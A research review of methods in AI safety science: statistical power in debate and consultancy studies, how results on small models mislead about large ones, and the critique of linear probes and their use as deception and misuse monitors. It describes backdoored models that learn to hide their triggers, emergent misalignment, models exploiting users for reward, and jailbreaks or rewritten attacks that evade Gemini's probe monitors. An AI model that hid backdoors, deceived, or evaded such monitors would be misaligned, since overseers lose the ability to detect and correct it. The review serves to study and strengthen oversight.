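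The first experiment tested whether the benefit of debate transfers to a related question, and the paper reports that it does. People answered the related question correctly 58.43% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The paper also argues that transfer is likely because these people did about as well as those who answered the original question after the debate, who were right 57.61% of the time. But the interval for that difference ran from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, and a 13-point loss would erase most of the gain from debate.

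The paper also concludes that consultancy does not improve accuracy, which fell by 2.5 points. Of the 80 people, 18 switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 switched the other way. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a 17-point loss to a 12-point gain. The data don't show that consultancy helps, but they don't rule out a gain close to the 16 points that debate produced.

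The p-value of 1.0 comes partly from the correction for multiple tests, and it doesn't prove that there was no effect. The team used the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a set by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, capping each result at 1. Without the correction, 52 right answers out of 89 on the related question would have a p-value of about 0.14 against guessing. That is still weak evidence, but stronger than a p-value of 1.0 suggests.

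The 2023 debate study found a similar null result in the sessions where GPT-4 replaced the human experts. The paper's introduction reports "no difference" between debate and consultancy, but with 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from roughly 15 points worse with debate to 10 points better. That range includes the ten-point advantage the paper found with human debaters, so the accuracy figures alone could not have shown that debate had stopped working. The evidence that GPT-4 debated badly comes from its repeated quotations and poor ratings.

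An *equivalence test* is the right tool for showing that two methods perform about equally well. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The 90% confidence interval has to lie within the margin. Someone deciding whether to drop a method needs only the half of the test that checks whether any benefit is smaller than the margin. The margin is a judgment about what would be useful, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results, because afterward they can always pick one that fits the interval.

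Establishing that two methods are equivalent takes a large sample. If both lead judges to the right answer 80% of the time, a study needs about 1,100 sessions per condition to have 80% power to show that they are within five percentage points of each other. A ten-point margin requires about 275, more than any of the human debate studies had in a single condition.

### A precise null and an imprecise one

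*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two pre-registered studies, each with a power analysis. Participants checked answers from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and few participants could answer them unaided.

The first study was partly a response to earlier work in which people talking to a model outscored both unaided people and the model alone. Its 192 participants each answered four questions after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Recchia and colleagues chose the sample size to give 85% power to detect a small advantage over the model, but the participants were right 71% of the time and the model 75% (p = 0.007). Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

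The model was wrong on one question in four, so only 192 of the 768 judgments, about 96 in each group, were on its wrong answers, where oversight matters most. On those questions, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The team had not planned that analysis, and a similar comparison in the second study, which tested a different kind of help, showed no advantage. Consultancy experiments that make the expert wrong half the time provide more wrong answers to study, but they make the expert less realistic.

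For the second study, the team hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they might look into. The study had 90% power to detect an improvement of about four correct answers out of 48. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19).

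This null result is far more informative than those from the debate studies. The team compared one score per person instead of treating the 5,088 answers as independent, and scores varied little between people. The interval for the difference runs from about three points worse with the list to about one point better, which excludes the eight-point gain the team was looking for. But the study tested a weak form of help, since experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions would steer a non-expert usefully. A better list might have worked, and testing more participants with this one would not have shown that.

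Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten those who only read a modern model's preferred answer. Even so, they limited their negative conclusion to simple methods and two-option questions.

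They also compared the main groups with ten people who had no AI help. Those ten were right 73% of the time, which the team described as comparable accuracy. With ten people whose scores varied widely, the interval around that figure is roughly 64% to 82%. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people in the main study. The team treated this comparison as exploratory, and it can't support firmer conclusions.

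*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a less precise null result. The trial tested whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory work that could also be misused. Among 153 participants, it found no significant overall benefit, but the interval around the estimate still allowed a sizeable one. If 153 people are split into two equal groups and half of the unaided group succeeds, the minimum detectable effect is about 22 percentage points. The trial is the largest public one of its kind, and Hong and colleagues guarded against selective reporting by pre-registering it and fixing the analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. Even so, it can't support the claim that such models don't help beginners.

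### What more certainty would cost

At two person-hours a session, the 514 sessions needed to detect a ten-point gap would take over 1,000 hours, assuming that consultancies take as long as debates. Detecting a five-point gap would take almost 3,800 hours. The 2023 study ran 413 sessions, including those with GPT-4, and took nearly a year from its pilots to its final results. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for each completed question, or about $89,000 before bonuses for the main groups in their second study.

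The 2023 team collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Splitting the same 250 sessions evenly would have raised the power from 46% to about 50%. Comparing debate with unaided judgment would reduce the required sample much more. Khan and colleagues found a 28-point gap between human judges who followed debates and those who had no help, which about 35 sessions per condition would detect. Detecting their ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy would take about 220 per condition. However, a comparison with unaided judges doesn't test whether adding an opponent helps judges more than talking with one expert.

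## Methods that fail on small models and work on large ones

A study with enough participants and everything the method needs can still produce a misleading null result because the language model is too small. Researchers often start with small models because they are cheap to train and run. GPT-4's weak performance as a debater in 2023 showed how much a result can depend on the model available at the time.

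A method can fail on a small model because it depends on an ability the model lacks. Asking a model to avoid stereotypes, for example, does nothing if the model can't follow instructions. A method may also only appear to fail, because it helps the small model slightly but the researchers use a measure that doesn't register small improvements.

### Gains that a pass-or-fail score misses

Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task, and each step has the same, independent chance of success. The model completes about 0.1% of tasks if that chance is 0.5, 3% if it is 0.7, and 35% if it is 0.9. A chart of completed tasks would therefore stay almost flat and then climb steeply, even if the model's chance of getting each step right had been improving steadily.

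The same thing can happen when researchers test a method. Suppose a method adds ten percentage points to the success rate of each step, on both small and large models. A small model that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 per step completes 0.6% of ten-step tasks instead of 0.1%, while a large model that goes from 0.85 to 0.95 completes 60% instead of 20%. By the sample-size formula used for the debate studies, detecting the small model's gain would take roughly 2,100 tasks per condition, compared with about 20 for the large model. Scoring each step separately would reduce the small model's requirement to about 385 steps per condition, or 39 tasks. A team that ran 100 tasks on the small model and counted only complete successes would probably see no more than one in either condition, and might report that the method had failed.

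*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps come from the choice of measure. They gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance on the longer problems jumped suddenly with model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the errors in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

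Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps never happen, and some later findings are hard to attribute to the choice of measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. On two sets of exam questions, performance still improved only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some discontinuities also appear as a split between training runs that differ only in random seed.

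A finer measure is worth trying after a null result on a small model, because it may detect a gain the first one missed. If it also finds no gain, the model may lack an ability the method needs, or the method may not work at all. Only testing on a larger model can help distinguish these explanations.

### Three early results that depended on size

When developers began training models on human preferences, a common worry was that this would make the models less capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward for further training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and compared their accuracy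 on seven language benchmarks before and after the training.

When Bai and colleagues trained language models with human feedback in 2022, the small models got worse at standard language tests, a loss that researchers call an *alignment tax*. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at questions without worked examples, and did about as well as before when examples were included. Bai and colleagues noted that extrapolating naively from research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions". They suspected that large models benefit because they are less likely to lose old skills while learning new ones.

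Using a larger model was not the only remedy, however. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw a similar loss of performance in InstructGPT, its own RLHF model, and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. A small-model result can reflect a poor training recipe as well as a lack of parameters.

In the second case, researchers first gave ethical advice in plain English to RoBERTa-large, a 345-million-parameter model, and its answers were no less biased. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) tested a similar idea on eight models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF on the same feedback data. One benchmark question is whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the text doesn't give enough information to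 tell.

Without instructions, larger models relied on stereotypes more. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes and to think about how to do so before answering cut the largest model's bias score by 84%. The researchers reported that the effect began at 22 billion parameters, and suggested that models of that size can both follow instructions and grasp concepts such as discrimination. The largest model could also overcorrect. In a test on law course admissions, it favoured white students by 3% without instructions and Black students by 7% with them.

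Ganguli and colleagues thought the earlier null result was mainly due to the small model, but they had also used a different benchmark and added RLHF, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of size. Later papers have challenged their finding. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold, as its title suggests. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and can't use feedback effectively when correcting themselves. The threshold of 22 billion parameters comes from one company's models at one time, and a model trained on better data might reach the same ability with fewer.

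*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes how Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained five OpenAI models to summarise passages and point out flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but still gave more helpful critiques of their own work. When the models used critiques to revise their summaries, the larger ones improved them, while the smaller ones made little or no progress. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to critique realistic work, so the same experiment might well have failed a few years earlier.

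In a separate experiment, people found planted flaws 45% of the time with critiques from the best model, compared with 27% without help. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend with size was fundamental. The five models had different pretraining data, so the team had to rank them by prediction error instead of by number of parameters. Results on artificial tasks were less clear. Even the large models seemed to recognise flaws that they didn't put into words, and that gap didn't clearly shrink with size.

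### When good news from small models is wrong

Small models can also make a method or a model look better than it will be at scale. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a public contest that found 11 kinds of task on which larger models did worse. In one category, the question contains an easy task that the model can mistake for the harder, intended one. Performance on some tasks improved again at still larger sizes, while on others it rose at first and then fell.

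A reversal doesn't mean that larger models have solved the problem. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the largest model did only about as well as the smallest, or worse, on many of the U-shaped tasks. Performance on four tasks kept falling with model size under the standard test, although adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning could change the pattern.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave them safety training. According to Canale's summary, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger. Researchers with only small models might have concluded that safety training removes backdoors.

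Canale also planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training that included the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples. Safety training without the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes. Knowing the trigger seems to have mattered more than model size in this experiment, and developers looking for a real backdoor would not know its trigger.

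Small models may also lack the problem that a safety method is supposed to fix. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured this effect in 13 models and found that it increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters hardly changed. This would explain why an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found no significant trend. A team that tested a remedy on an 8-billion-parameter model could credit it with preventing misalignment that would not have happened anyway.

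The correlation depends heavily on the largest models. The three biggest effects came from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and from GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. But separate evidence comes from a single model family. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on medical data, and the 32-billion-parameter version gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

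### Measuring oversight and safety training across sizes

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games where a "Guard" tries to catch or control a "Houdini". They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then plotted each model's score at the game against its score for general ability.

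"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" proposes that skill at a game stays flat until a model reaches some minimum ability, then rises linearly, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. Results from a simple counting game broadly fit this pattern. If it holds for oversight methods, a test that uses only models below the minimum will find no effect however good the method is, and a test that uses only models on the rising part will not show that the gains are about to stop.

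In debate, judges usually got better as their general ability rose, while debaters' success at misleading them stayed about constant. On one of the four question sets, neither side changed much. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, attackers gained more from general ability than monitors did, because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

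Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger, allowing for a chain of increasingly able overseers. The figures were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a wargame about an AI trying to escape. Debate's figure is less impressive because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates assume that the fitted lines don't level off, though the team's own model predicts they eventually will.

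Canale's study instead measures how much work is needed to bring a model to a fixed safety standard. It assumes this burden grows as Nᵅ, where N is the model's size. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. For the Qwen2.5 models, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but the data were not precise enough to show whether the true value was above or below 1.

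The first two figures are encouraging, but the curves became steeper at the larger sizes. Canale proves that if the burden is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models will underestimate how fast it grows in large ones. Suppose the burden is 10N⁰·⁵ + 0.1N¹·⁵, with N in billions of parameters. Measurements at 1 and 10 billion give an exponent of about 0.54, but the local exponent is 1 at 100 billion and 1.4 at 1,000 billion. Extending the small-model trend to 1,000 billion would give about an eighth of the true burden.

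This is one researcher's preprint, based on a light form of fine-tuning and two-choice tests, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. Canale also found that most published comparisons of model sizes cover only two to five models.

### What to check before extending a trend

To measure how model size affects a method, researchers need to retune its settings for each model. Otherwise they may be measuring how well one set of settings transfers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a context marked by an invented word, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice inside that context. Outside the context, one version gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the earlier training. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models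 from the same family with 30 or 550 billion parameters, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a sign that the method is sensitive to its training settings. A team that started with the 30-billion-parameter model might therefore have dropped the method.

Researchers need to run the baseline at every model size. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that adds comments about safety to a model's pretraining text. The method beat ordinary safety training at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But ordinary safety training improved quickly at recognising unsafe content as models grew, so the method's advantage might be much smaller in a large model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its own method's advantage over a standard technique instead grew across three sizes of Qwen3. Researchers also disagree about whether steering weakens as models grow.

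One family of models is not enough to establish such a trend. With a larger training set, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reduced harmful responses by 35.3 points in Qwen3-8B but only 6.6 in LLaMA-3-8B, although both have about 8 billion parameters. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, and in most open model families the larger versions were more vulnerable to attack. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters. Beyond that, the kind of safety training mattered more than size.

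The relationship between model size and harmful behaviour can reverse from one task to another, so a strong trend on a single task may not hold more generally. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested 11 models in three simulated settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting users. Larger models behaved less harmfully in a therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harmful behaviour) but more harmfully in settings about personal advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

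Safety results may also improve with model size for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models that planned actions for robots and found that larger models produced more safe plans, mostly because they were better at planning. A separate score for safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of model size. Researchers should therefore report a model's general ability at the task alongside the safety result.

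The smallest models need the most test questions, because their success rates are often too low for a short test to measure. Partial-credit scores and results broken down by difficulty also help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even when performance on each group changes smoothly. Several training runs at each size would show whether a jump is larger than the variation between runs.

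Finally, researchers can leave out the largest model, fit the trend to the others and check whether it predicts the missing result. In the power-law example, the fit to models of 1 and 10 billion parameters predicts a burden of about 120 at 100 billion, but the true value is 200, so one extra model would reveal that the exponent was not constant. A correct prediction supports extending the trend a little further, but it can't rule out a change at sizes nobody has tested.

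## Linear probes and the control-task critique

In the late 2010s, researchers who used linear probes on language models kept reporting high accuracy. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups asked what that accuracy proved and showed that a successful probe is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. Their work did not show that probes are poor detectors, and AI developers now use them for detection.

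### How researchers train a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wanted to see what each layer of an image classifier contributes. They took the activations h that a layer produced for each training image and fitted a classifier to predict the image's label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities p that add up to one. Fitting adjusts W and b, but not the network, to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. It cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so a poor score reflects the activations and not bad luck in the fitting. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points.

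In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time and a probe near the output 31% of the time. The error fell at almost every step in between. A later layer can't contain more information about the photograph than the earlier layer it came from, so the error fell because the information became easier for a simple classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion much more easily in the picture.

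They also placed probes in a small digit classifier before training it. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well even on an untrained network.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes were finding grammar in a language model's activations or learning it from their own training examples. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using a standard task in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

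To build a *control task*, they drew a random part of speech for every distinct word in the vocabulary, picking common ones more often. Each word kept its label wherever it appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence and "quickly" a plural noun. These labels have nothing to do with English grammar, so ELMo can't have learned them. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then trained the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, and defined *selectivity* as the difference:

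selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe with a hidden layer can learn more complicated rules than a linear one. Here the hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Most English words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorises a word list will look as if it has found grammar. On a harder task, finding which other word each word in a sentence depends on, the one-hidden-layer probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

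Hewitt and Liang concluded that the most selective probes they tested were linear, or bilinear for pairs of words, even after they had tuned the others. They warned that these probes could also memorise a good deal, as the 71.2% shows. They advised choosing probes more carefully, and nothing in the paper is a reason to stop using linear ones.

Selectivity can also change how a result is interpreted. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), which had led researchers to think the first layer represented parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to identify the input word.

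Other researchers soon criticised the control task itself. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it gets the same label every time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the task unlike language, because the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the activations contain nothing useful for predicting them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises complex probes.

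Even so, researchers still use the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to study models' step-by-step reasoning, where a probe might score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. The adapted control shuffles labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperform it.

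### Readable does not mean used

A probe can pass the control test and still mislead, because the model may not use what the probe reads.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense on separate sentences, with no verb appearing in both the probe's training and test sets. For one typical architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on a comparison model whose training data varied in tense. Guessing would give 50%.

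Most of that information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with. When the models started from random embeddings, probe accuracy dropped to just over 60%, but was still about the same whether or not tense had been useful. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial version of the task using strings of letters, where the letter "c" appeared at random and had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still detect it well above chance.

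Another way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove the property from its activations and see how its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model from Google. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Because deleting any directions may make predictions worse, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

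A probe could predict whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing the 36 directions that carried this information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could also identify parts of speech, in 12 coarse categories, with 92.3% accuracy. Removing the 264 directions that carried this information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%. BERT's last step seems to depend on parts of speech but not on whether a word begins a phrase, though a probe can detect both.

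Elazar and colleagues also reported that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with that property's importance for word prediction. They tested only six properties, so a rank correlation had to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and the test would have missed most real relationships. The phrase-boundary example is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

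Deleting a probe's directions may also delete other features, and the damage may come from losing those. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a set-up designed to favour the probe, it gave some weight to features other than the intended one. Elazar and colleagues had partly checked for this by giving the deleted labels back to the model, which restored performance for most properties but not for the grammatical links between words. To erase those links, they had removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have 768 dimensions.

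Some evidence supported probing. In a 2018 study described in Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations while it processed sentences. The model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so the probe had found something the model used. Belinkov concluded that a probe alone can show how easy a property is to extract, but that only interventions like this one can show whether the model relies on it.

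### The claims that fall and those that survive

A researcher with an accurate probe might claim that the activations contain the property, that the model learned it for its task, or that the model relies on it when answering. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment showed that probe accuracy does not establish that the model learned the property for its task, and amnesic probing showed that it does not establish reliance. Accuracy still supports the claim that the activations contain the property, provided the researcher has checked that the probe did not simply memorise it.

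The critique also bears on probes that fail, because a linear probe can miss information that a model represents. Hewitt and Liang found that non-linear probes were more accurate than the bilinear one at finding which word depends on which, and they thought that a bilinear probe couldn't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. For linear probes, then, Ravichander and colleagues went too far in thinking that a negative result could be more meaningful than a positive one. Elazar and colleagues also went too far in writing that a model can't use information that a probe predicts no better than chance.

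None of these papers rejected probes for purposes other than finding out what information a model uses. Ravichander and colleagues limited their critique to that use, and added that probes can show what information is available to someone who wants to use the activations for another task. Belinkov's survey makes the same point. Monitoring a model for signs of misuse is one such task, so anyone who read the critique as a reason not to build a monitor went beyond the evidence.

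### Probes for truth and deception

Alignment researchers used probes for a different purpose, to find out whether a model represents its own statement as false. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and searched for a direction that gave the pair probabilities adding up to one. Sam Marks and Max Tegmark then fitted probes to simple true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. To test whether models used the direction they found, they changed activations along it, which made models treat false statements as true. Andy Zou and colleagues named this kind of work *representation engineering* in 2023 and extended it to concepts such as honesty.

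In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a linear probe on models with planted backdoors, using very simple examples, such as the model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. They found that the probe could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They warned that because they had planted the backdoors themselves, deception that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

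By 2025 several groups were training probes to detect deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could separate deceptive from honest arguments written by models. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy in models above 7 billion and over 90% in versions trained to reason step by step. The study also used the repeated-deletion method from amnesic probing and found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model. A single probe reads one direction, so it may miss kinds of deception that show up along others, a limitation reflected in the title of another study, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

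In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) at first found the opposite trend, with probes trained in the standard way getting worse as Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar traced this to narrow training data. Probes trained on text in varied styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The early failures seem to have come more from the training examples than from the limits of linear probes, although new styles are a milder test than new kinds of lie.

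Lie detectors have drawn more serious criticism. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early truth probes, one of them from Burns and colleagues, and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued that such methods would probably not work even if language models do have beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on conversations in which the model plays characters who assert false things. It reports that the probes differ mainly in their training data, that a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle in conversation, and that several probes presented as deception detectors were trained on examples of lying. A detector of false statements can wrongly flag a model that plays a flat-earther without deceiving anyone, and can miss a model that deceives by choosing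 which true things to mention.

### Probes as monitors in deployed systems

Companies that run large models want to catch people using them for cyberattacks or weapons. They can have a second language model read every request, but this may double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that two earlier studies led by Cunningham found probes promising for detecting misuse. Their team at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and this work informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

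The simplest probe, which scores each *token* (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores, failed badly when the inputs changed. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% when the team hid attack requests among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, because averaging diluted the scores of the few tokens that revealed the attack. It also missed 70% of attacks disguised with publicly known *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

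The simple probe averaged its scores across the prompt. Tracking the highest recent score instead cut the misses on long prompts to under 2%, but raised false alarms on 75% of innocent multi-turn conversations about security. The version the team chose for further tests passes the activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and uses the highest of these averages as its score. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long innocent prompts. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts would have given similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

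The chosen probe scored 2.64% on a combined error measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. On the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and the smaller Flash Lite scored 3.71%. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperformed every language model, but it scored 2.50% in their main results, worse than Flash. The more important result is that the probes came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

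Used alone, even a good probe would raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks if they were short and undisguised. At its measured false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it would also flag about 7,000 innocent requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be genuine. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

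When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attacks as innocent-sounding stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. They say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What the critique still threatens

Researchers who use probes to monitor misuse never had to answer the critique, because a monitor only needs a signal that correlates with harmful requests and keeps doing so on new inputs. The model doesn't have to use that signal, and nonlinear probes are acceptable too. The best probes for Gemini contain small neural networks, the type of probe Hewitt and Liang had found least selective. A probe that has merely memorised its training examples will fail on prompts from other sources, so tests on changed inputs now do much of what control tasks did.

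A probe can be useful because it finds information that a model has but doesn't use. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a probe that scored insecure code above its corrected version 61 to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked directly, the models gave the right verdict on both versions in only 1 to 13% of pairs, and otherwise gave the same answer for both. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the probe only narrowly beat the best way of prompting the models.

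A signal that a probe can detect is not always useful, however. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes for *hallucination*, the confident invention of facts. In models above 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence in its output predicted hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. Adjusting the activations along the probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models, as one would expect if the models did not use the information the probe detected. The probe's remaining advantage was that it can warn of a hallucination before the model has written anything.

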